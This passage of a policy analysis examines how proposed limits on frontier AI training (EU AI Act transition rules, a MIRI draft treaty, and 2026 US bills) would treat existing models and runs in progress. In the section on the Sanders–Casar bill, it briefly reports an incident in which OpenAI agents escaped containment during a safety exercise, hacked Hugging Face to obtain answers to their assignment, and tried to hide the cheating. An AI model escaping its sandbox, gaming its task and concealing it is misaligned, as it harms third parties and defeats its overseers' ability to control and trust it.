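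A model's status seems especially uncertain if its developer takes a checkpoint from before the cutoff and resumes pretraining on trillions of new tokens. The developer could call this a continuation of the first run, while a regulator could call it a second large run. If Nesov is right that OpenAI and Anthropic extend their original pretraining runs between releases, some frontier models are already made this way.

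Developers must comply by August 2027 however many times they update an old model, which limits how much any of this matters. American power plants had no such deadline, and their owners rebuilt them and called the work maintenance. A draft treaty covered in the next section is stricter and limits post-training directly.

### High-risk systems and outright prohibitions

Article 111(2) uses nearly the opposite method. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in border control, in law enforcement, or as safety components in regulated products. A system that was on the market before the relevant duties began remains exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption has no general end date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

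*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, explains in its preamble that if a company lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the cutoff, it may keep selling units of the same design without certification. So a manufacturer could sell a single unit the day before the cutoff and the rest over the next ten years. If the design changes significantly, the exemption ends and the manufacturer must meet all the rules for high-risk systems.

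This gives companies a reason not to change their designs. Suppose certification costs €500,000 and a redesign that would improve the system's accuracy is worth €300,000 to the company. Without the exemption, the company would have to pay for certification anyway, so it would make the improvement. With the exemption, only the redesigned system would require certification, which costs more than the redesign is worth, so the company keeps the less accurate system.

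General-purpose models have the reverse problem, since developers can change them freely but their extra time ends on a fixed date. A frontier licensing ban with exemptions would probably need both a fixed end date and a limit on changes. Without the limit, developers could do heavy post-training for two years before the exemption ended. Old models could stay in use indefinitely if there were no end date, though a ban might tolerate that.

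Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, with no exemption for existing systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that the prohibitions apply to all systems, whatever their release date. The 2026 amendments added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendments appeared on 24 July and this ban took effect on 2 December, so companies had just over four months' notice and no phase-out period.

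Article 5 is in one way a closer precedent for a frontier ban than the rules on general-purpose models, because it forbids practices rather than attaching conditions to them. But the new ban applies to selling and using the systems, and according to the preamble to the amendments, it should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. Companies can often comply by adding safeguards, but safeguards would not make a forbidden training run lawful.

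### What the 2026 amendments moved

In July 2025, when companies were asking for a delay, a Commission spokesman replied that "there is no grace period", according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The duties for general-purpose models did begin on time the following month, but a year later the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, days before the first of them were due to start.

| Rule | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
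|---|---|---|
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cutoff for exempting those systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cutoff for exempting those systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems must mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
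| General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The new text also changes the exemption's cutoff from a fixed calendar date to the day the duties begin, so any postponement of the duties now exempts more systems.

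The window for qualifying for the exemption grew by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by two years for systems in regulated products, although the latter's duties start only one year later than before. Under the old text, a medical device with a high-risk AI component that first went on sale in January 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. Now it can remain exempt for as long as its design stays essentially the same.

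The postponement therefore rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare for August 2026. They saved money that other companies had spent earlier than necessary, and they can release new systems until the end of 2027 without ever certifying them, provided they don't change those systems much.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the next deadline. In this example, compliance costs €1 million if a company prepares on time. If it waits, it pays €3 million if the deadline holds, because of rushed work and lost sales, and nothing if the deadline moves. Waiting is then cheaper if the chance of postponement is above two-thirds, since one-third of €3 million is €1 million. Few companies would have put the chance that high in 2024, but more might now.

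Delay would do more damage in a frontier ban, because developers could use the time to train. At the speeds assumed earlier, a fifth of Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16 months, enough for ten runs the size of Grok 4's. If the cutoff moved with the effective date, as it now does for high-risk systems, every model from those runs that reached the qualifying stage would be exempt. A drafter can avoid this by setting the cutoff as a calendar date and keeping that date even if the effective date is delayed.

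The amendments did not change Article 111(3), so developers of older general-purpose models still have to comply by August 2027, though that date could change.

### Did developers rush to release before August 2025?

If the extra time had mattered much to developers, they would have brought releases forward to July 2025 and released few models in August. The table lists nine prominent releases in the four weeks on either side of the cutoff.

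| Release | Developer | Date in 2025 | Days from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 24 before |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 11 July | 22 before |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 22 July | 11 before |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 28 July | 5 before |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 August | 1 before |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August | 3 after |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | 3 after |
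| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 5 after |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 21 August | 19 after |

Five releases came before the cutoff and four after it, so the timing shows no sign of a rush to beat it. The tightest cluster came in the first week after the cutoff, when OpenAI and Anthropic made three releases in three days. OpenAI almost certainly knew the date, and it would have had good reason to release GPT-5 a week earlier if the extra time had been worth much to it.

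Gemini 2.5 Deep Think looks like the release most likely to have been timed to beat the deadline, but Google had little to gain from that timing. It had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if Deep Think was a further development of that model, it would have had the extra time even if released after the deadline. The same rule could also cover Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic presented as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, released in May. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, Opus 4.1 would have until August 2027 despite arriving three days after the cutoff.

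This is a weak test. Nine releases are too few to reveal a small effect, and a different choice of "prominent" models could shift the balance by one or two. The dates are for each model's general launch, and some models may have reached European customers later. A developer might also have hurried its work and still missed the cutoff. Judging by the table, though, a large rush is unlikely, at least among the leading American companies.

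Developers most likely didn't rush because the extra time was worth little to them. The EU could not impose fines in the first year, and companies that signed the code of practice could expect patience. A developer that planned to release anything after August 2025 also needed a copyright policy and a safety process for the new model, so delaying the same work for an old one saved little work. In the condition for rushing set out earlier, p was 1 and q was high for a finished model, but G was small. G would be far larger under a ban, so the developers' calm in 2025 is little evidence of how they would behave then.

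### Older models since enforcement began

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, drafted the documents, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

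The Office still seems to prefer persuasion. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

None of this appears to have been aimed at models released before August 2025. The Commission could not fairly penalise their developers yet for missing duties that they have until August 2027 to meet. But it may need to decide well before then which models qualify for the extra time. A developer that claims extra time for a current product would have to show that the product shares a pretraining run with a model released before the cutoff. Companies usually keep that information private, and some may prefer to comply early rather than reveal it.

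By August 2027 the older models will all be at least two years old. Developers will probably have withdrawn many of them from sale and may see little point in documenting those. The deadline will therefore matter most for models with published weights, which a developer cannot withdraw, and for any current product whose developer still relies on an earlier release date.

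## A draft treaty that limits further training of existing models

The EU AI Act lets the original developer of an older model go on post-training it without limit. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would cap such training at a small fraction of what it takes to build a frontier model (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which might take decades. Barnett is one of the draft's four authors, and the regime in his later paper builds on it.

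The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical agency would run the system day to day. Either country could veto the agency's decisions. The authors accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and they call their numbers best guesses.

### The limits

The draft sets one limit for new models and a lower one for post-training, which includes any further training of older models.

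| Compute in one run | Training a new model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer's government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The agency can ask for checkpoints and pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

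These limits are very low by current standards. Marin's open training run, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. Grok 4's training run used 500 times the main limit. At the speeds assumed earlier, a fifth of the Colossus 2 site would reach the post-training limit in 14 minutes.

The draft settles most of the counting problems raised earlier. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so developers can't lower their total by using lower-precision numbers. Large searches for the best training settings also count as training runs if they update a model's parameters, so the draft covers at least some of the experiments that precede a final run.

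### Why older models could stay in use

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models of any size indefinitely. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025. Epoch AI had by then found 33 above 10^25 FLOP, so the number above 10^24 was probably near the top of that range or higher. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from running them. They think states could still prevent large modifications, because those take far more computing power than running a model does.

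The exemption also rests on the assumption that no existing model is dangerous. The authors judged in August 2025 that using existing models did not obviously seem likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release because of its abilities, already casts doubt on that assumption.

The post-training cap is much stricter than anything in the EU's rules. In the earlier example, a developer added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a released model and kept its extra time. The draft treaty would limit a single run to 10^23 FLOP, one two-hundredth of that amount. A developer could still fix many faults with that much training, but could not rebuild the model. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a model of Marin's size on about 725 billion more tokens, or 4% of its original training.

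### What happens to a run in progress

The draft has no specific rule for training runs under way when the treaty enters into force. A government would have to infer how to treat them from the definitions, under which any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" counts as post-training.

The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether a half-trained checkpoint is an AI that someone has already created. It defines AI broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring such things as cognition, planning or learning. A language model can write passable text long before its pretraining ends, so many checkpoints would meet the definition. But the draft doesn't define "created", and a developer could argue that a model doesn't exist until its first training run is finished.

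If the checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer may add only 10^23 FLOP in a run. If it does not, the run is still pretraining and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, but it is unclear whether compute spent before the treaty counts toward that limit. The table applies each reading to two invented runs: a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP that is 60% complete and a small run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP that is half complete.

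| Reading | Frontier run (4 × 10^25 FLOP left) | Small run (4.5 × 10^23 FLOP left) |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint is an existing AI | May add 10^23 FLOP | May add 10^23 FLOP |
| The run is still pretraining, and earlier compute counts | Must stop at once | May finish with approval |
| The run is still pretraining, and earlier compute doesn't count | May add 10^24 FLOP | May finish with approval |

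The frontier developer can't finish its run under any of these readings, because even the most generous allows only 2.5% of the compute it still needs. The choice of reading matters more for the small run. If its checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer must abandon a run that it could, with approval, start again from scratch the next day. That absurd result suggests that the rule was meant for finished models, but the checkpoint probably does count on the wording alone.

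Under another clause, a government that discovers a run above the limits must report it to the agency and halt it, and the developer may resume only if the agency approves. The clause is probably meant for illegal runs, but its wording also fits a lawful run that is over the limit on the treaty's first day. The developer would then have to stop but could keep its checkpoint, since the clause does not require deletion.

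The draft sets no criteria or deadline for approving a restart. Because of the veto, the United States and China could each block the restart of a run in the other country, and would have good reason to if the run would put their rival ahead. Under the treaty, a run continued without approval would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

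Developers must get approval before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which is impossible if the run began before the treaty took effect. Presumably they would have to pause and apply. How long they waited could depend on the version of the draft. In the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that time (If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*). Under the November text, a developer that received no answer would have to keep waiting.

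### A cap on each run or on the total

The ban covers any post-training "run" above 10^23 FLOP, but the clause doesn't add up successive runs on the same model. The authors' commentary elsewhere describes the limits in terms of the total operations used to train an AI, so they may have meant a total, but the article itself doesn't specify one.

A developer could finish the frontier run in the example by splitting the remaining training into 400 runs of 10^23 FLOP, but each would need approval, and inspectors would surely notice the pattern. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, however, need no approval or report. A hundred of them would add 10^24 FLOP, ten times the cap, and a fifth of Colossus 2 could do them all in 2.3 hours.

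Monitors at the data centre might catch this. The agency's head could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days, and for longer if the United States and China agreed. But it would be simpler to cap the total compute that anyone may add to a model after the treaty takes effect, counting all versions descended from it together.

### Six stages without dates

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach the treaty in stages. They present this as one hypothetical path rather than a recommendation and don't say how long any stage would last.

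| Stage | What governments do | Effect on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare shared principles and begin tracking chips | None |
| 2 | Exchange confidential reports on powerful systems | Governments give notice of major runs |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them | No ban yet, though countries make unspecified safety commitments |
| 4 | Put the treaty into effect | The limits apply |
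| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe | The limits continue |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely | Governments apply the solutions found in stage 5 |

Developers would therefore have three stages to train in before the ban, and they would probably know the limits by the third. If the third stage lasted a year, a fifth of Colossus 2 could perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, about 3,800 times the coming limit. Any model finished before the ban could stay in use indefinitely, while competitors could no longer train anything close to it. Both q and G would be high in the condition for rushing set out earlier.

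Developers would need to finish both the first run and most of their reinforcement learning before the deadline, because the post-training cap would allow little reinforcement learning afterwards. To fit both in, they might shorten the first run or cut back on safety work.

The notices in stage 2 could help prevent this by giving governments a list of large runs. Negotiators could then announce at the start of stage 3 that only runs already on the list would qualify for any exemption. The staged plan doesn't include such a cutoff or a freeze on new runs during the talks.

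Governments might also rush to act before a ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warns that a government with a year's notice that inspectors would come for its chips might set up a secret data centre first. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips.

Under the draft, governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. The training limits would already apply, but inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in those 120 days, forty times the main limit. The authors consider giving the largest data centres only ten days and smaller ones longer, but worry that a staggered schedule would give states more chances to hide chips.

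### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI. Four of them specify compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
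| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |

The main limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so the choice of limit greatly affects how many runs a ban would interrupt. Marin's run would fall below every limit in the table except those in the MIRI draft. Grok 4's run would violate the two bans with lower limits, but under the other two proposals its developer would need only a licence.

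The comparison does not cover transition rules. Of the four, only the MIRI draft has a numerical cap on post-training, and its definition of older models is the closest thing to a transition rule in the table. The licence in *A Narrow Path* depends on whether a change makes a model more capable. It could therefore also cover updates to older models, and a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting an update into small runs.

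Miotti also limits a cluster's speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre limits it to 10^20. A speed limit could slow a rush to train models before the deadline if it took effect when lawmakers announced the ban. At 10^19 operations a second, one cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about a twelfth of what a fifth of Colossus 2 could perform in that time.

Two other proposals treat existing work very differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would require states to ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above its highest threshold. On that wording, an existing model above that threshold would become illegal the day the treaty took effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes strict oversight and audits above a threshold, so a run in progress could presumably continue if it passed the audits.

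### Objections to such low limits

A low limit deprives the world of useful AI, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They say the goal is to allow the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect models trained within the limit to improve by the time a treaty takes effect, as training methods get better.

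Readers will judge the case for the treaty mainly by how likely they think a catastrophe is. The authors argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% will give more weight to the lost medical and scientific progress, which the exceptions for particular uses would only partly restore.

Others would prefer to wait until models are closer to being dangerous. Scher compares that to driving toward a cliff in fog. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. This argument also counts against letting developers finish their runs, because the largest run in progress may produce the dangerous model.

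MIRI notes that researchers understand the link between compute and ability much less well for post-training than for pretraining. A small amount of well-chosen training might therefore improve an old model more than the cap suggests. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

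The practical objection seems harder to answer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and it would look much like an ordinary commercial building from above.

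The post-training cap is harder still to enforce. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and could perform 10^23 FLOP in 29 days. Anyone can download an older model with published weights and train it there. The proposal would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to find such clusters. Those methods might work against companies, which employ many people and need to sell what they make, but would be weaker against a government willing to keep a small project secret.

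Some critics object that the draft is too lenient because it doesn't require the chips to be destroyed. A country that broke the treaty could start training again quickly, perhaps from a checkpoint it had kept, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. The drafters kept the chips so that people could go on using existing models, and they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

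### How the treaty would end

The prospects for a stopped run also depend on how long the ban lasts. The MIRI draft sets no end date. Its authors suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems and agree on which methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

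In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how existing arms control and environmental treaties end, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most focus on what happens if one country wants to leave. Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

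A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke points out that developers who expect the treaty to lapse could spend its last months getting chips, data and old checkpoints ready to start training the day after it ended. Ending the treaty only when safety conditions are met would avoid a known end date, but companies would then work to meet the letter of those conditions. Someone who wanted the ban to continue could also try to stop the conditions from being met, for example by causing an AI accident if the treaty required an absence of accidents.

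Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. This assumes that the members still have their chips, which the MIRI draft would take from any country that left. A developer whose government withdraws would therefore have a much better chance of resuming a stopped run under Finke's proposal than under the MIRI draft.

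Governments could also end the ban gradually by raising the compute limit in steps, which is how Finke expects it to end. The status of half-trained models would then matter again. If the main limit rose to 10^26 FLOP, the developer of the frontier run in the example could finish it, provided its checkpoint counted as an unfinished run. If the checkpoint counted as an existing AI, the post-training cap would still apply, and governments would have to raise it separately.

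## American bills of 2026 that would pause training at once

Governments would probably take years to negotiate a treaty like MIRI's, but Congress could stop large training runs in the United States on the day a president signed the law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have written a bill to do this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, and it would pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for it.

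Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and he and Casar unveiled the text on 23 September. The announcement referred to a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

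### How the pause would work

The pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. It would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", or forced closure.

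Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Marin's open training run could continue because it is a quarter of the threshold. Grok 4's run used 50 times the threshold, so the pause would stop runs of similar size.

The pause has no fixed length, because Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate confirm its head, and the staff then write the rules. Supporters of a long pause could delay any of these steps, while an administration that wanted training to resume could hire quickly and write lenient rules. A developer with a half-finished run would not know whether to keep its chips and staff ready for six months or three years.

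### What the definitions mean for existing models

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, lists no exemption for training runs in progress or existing models. Without one, whether the ban covers a given model depends on what counts as developing an advanced system.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP and has completed 6 × 10^24 on the day the law takes effect. If the pause applies only to systems that have reached 10^25 FLOP, the developer may keep training until just short of that threshold, which would take about nine hours on a fifth of Colossus 2. If the pause applies to any attempt to build such a system, the developer must stop immediately. The broader interpretation seems more likely, because the department would later review plans before development starts and so would judge a run by its intended size. A run that had already passed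 10^25 FLOP would have to stop under either interpretation.

The developer could probably keep its checkpoint, because the summary provides for destroying superintelligence but not other advanced systems. However, it defines superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. A checkpoint that needed only a few more days of routine training to get there might meet that definition.

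A pause on development might not cover a model that is finished but unreleased. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes federal approval as a condition that would apply once the rules were in place. A developer could therefore argue that it was free to release the model during the pause, before anyone had the power to review it. Lawmakers could prevent this by forbidding the release of any new advanced system until the proposed AI department can examine it. They would also have to decide whether the developer may use the model internally in the meantime.

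| Model on the day the law takes effect | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run above 10^25 FLOP | Cannot start | Needs a charter and a submitted plan |
| Run in progress, above 10^25 FLOP | Must stop | Probably needs the same to resume |
| Run in progress, below 10^25 FLOP but meant to pass it | Must stop at once or just short of the threshold | Probably needs the same to resume |
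| Finished, unreleased | No further training, but release may be legal | Needs approval before release |
| In public use | Stays in use, but without further training | The seller needs a charter |

The last row assumes that further training counts as development. If so, developers could not even retrain a released model to fix a security fault. The EU's guidelines let the original developer do any amount of post-training, and the MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP in a run, so this would be the strictest rule of the three.

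Released models would be exempt until their sellers needed charters. According to the summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers often remove a capability by training the model further, so the pause would need an exception for repairs the department ordered.

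The law would treat a released model much more harshly if it counted as superintelligence. Its use would be forbidden, and the department would supervise its destruction. The summary's definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which could arguably include developers' best current models. By 23 September, ABC News and Roll Call were describing the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability, which would put fewer current models at risk.

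Some current models might still be illegal because of certain abilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference could determine whether a company must withdraw a product or only accept closer monitoring. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in the Hugging Face incident, so at least one developer already has models that have shown signs of deception.

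### Half-built data centres and models awaiting tests

An earlier Sanders bill plainly covers unfinished work. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced as S. 4214 on 25 March, the building or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The word "proceed" means that a half-built site must stop. The same wording in a training bill would also require a half-finished run to stop.

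S. 4214 would let training continue at existing sites but prevent their owners from adding computing power, which would limit the size of later runs. The largest known site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a one-year freeze would leave it at less than a third of the size it would otherwise have reached.

The bill does not define "upgrading". Replacing failed chips with the same model is presumably a repair. Replacing them with chips twice as fast looks like an upgrade, but the owner may say that the old chips are no longer for sale. Power plant owners and regulators fought over a very similar distinction for decades. The data centre bill sets no fines for building during the moratorium either, although the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

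Only a further law could end the moratorium. That law would have to end it expressly, provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and set conditions on new data centres, such as union jobs and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. A future Congress could ignore these requirements and repeal the moratorium, but an agency could not lift it by declaring that it had finished its work.

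An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would regulate release instead of training. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it as S. 2938 in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. To deploy an advanced system, developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their models' code, training data and weights.

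Training could continue throughout, but the 90 days allowed for starting the programme create a problem for models ready for release. The ban on deployment has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply from enactment, when there might be no programme to join. A strict interpretation would unintentionally keep new models off the market for up to 90 days. On a more lenient view, developers cannot break a duty to join a programme that does not exist, so they could release models untested until it starts.

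The bill makes no exception for models already on sale. It defines deployment to include providing access, so a company selling daily access to an old model would also need to join the programme. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, or $90 million for 90 days. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $42 million a day for computing capacity, so the minimum fine for 90 days would equal roughly two days of those payments. A court could set a higher fine, but a developer in a hurry might treat the minimum as a fee for not complying.

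| | Sanders and Casar's bill | S. 4214 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Development of systems at or above 10^25 FLOP | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Deployment by developers outside the testing programme |
| When it starts | On enactment | On enactment | Programme due within 90 days |
| Run in progress | Must stop, unless an exemption applies | Can continue on existing chips | Can continue |
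| When it ends | When the department is staffed and has set rules | When Congress passes a law ending it | Programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

### Developers can read a bill before it becomes law

Even if a law takes effect immediately, developers will have had notice of it since the first credible announcement. They can read the bill when its sponsors publish it, follow it through committees and votes, and prepare at every stage.

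Sanders promised on 3 September to pause development "immediately". More than 90 days have passed since then, enough for a fifth of Colossus 2 to perform 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the speeds assumed earlier, or 93 times the threshold. The sponsors' first summary did not specify this threshold, so for almost three weeks developers could not tell exactly which runs the pause would cover, though anyone planning a very large run could guess that it would be included.

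The other two bills have been public for longer, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* show that neither had moved past referral to a committee by June 2026. S. 2938 had been public for eight months by then. Any of the three bills that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

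Most bills never pass, and a developer would waste money if it rushed every time a senator proposed a ban. ABC News considered Sanders and Casar's bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November, although President Trump could still veto the bill. In the earlier example, a 12.5% chance of a ban was enough to make rushing worthwhile. A bill's chance of becoming law would probably exceed that well before the president signed it, perhaps when a committee approved it or one house voted for it.

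Developers could keep training even while a bill awaits the president's signature. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. In that time, a single run using all of Colossus 2 could match the compute used to train Grok 4.

A pause on development also in effect creates a cutoff date at the end of training, even if lawmakers don't intend one. A developer that finishes training before the president signs the bill can keep using its model, while one that needs another week must stop training. The later need for a charter makes finishing before the signing less valuable, but only if developers believe the department might refuse one. Lawmakers could make that threat credible by stating in the bill that models completed after its announcement will get no preference when the department grants charters.

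Congress could give developers less warning of a pause by adding it to another bill shortly before the final vote. Members would then have little time to find mistakes such as the gap for unreleased models. A fuller debate would probably produce a better law, but would give developers longer to act before the pause began.

### Company leaders call for a slowdown

Two weeks after Sanders's announcement, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all recently said AI development needs to slow down. They spoke after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity.

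According to the findings in S. 4214, Amodei said earlier in 2026 that he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. In September, Amodei published an essay setting out some steps a company could take alone and others that would need governments.

Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also hoped that leading developers, with help from democratic governments, would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

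Amodei expected agreements with rival states to be harder. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, and testing models before release would be more difficult. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops improved versions of itself. He argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

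### A waiting period for each new model

Such a speed limit could require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. They could test the new model during that time.

A developer that needed 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one would finish about three a year. A 90-day wait between models would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, or fewer than two models a year. If AI had shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would cut output from twelve models a year to three. The rule would therefore slow development most when it was moving fastest. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

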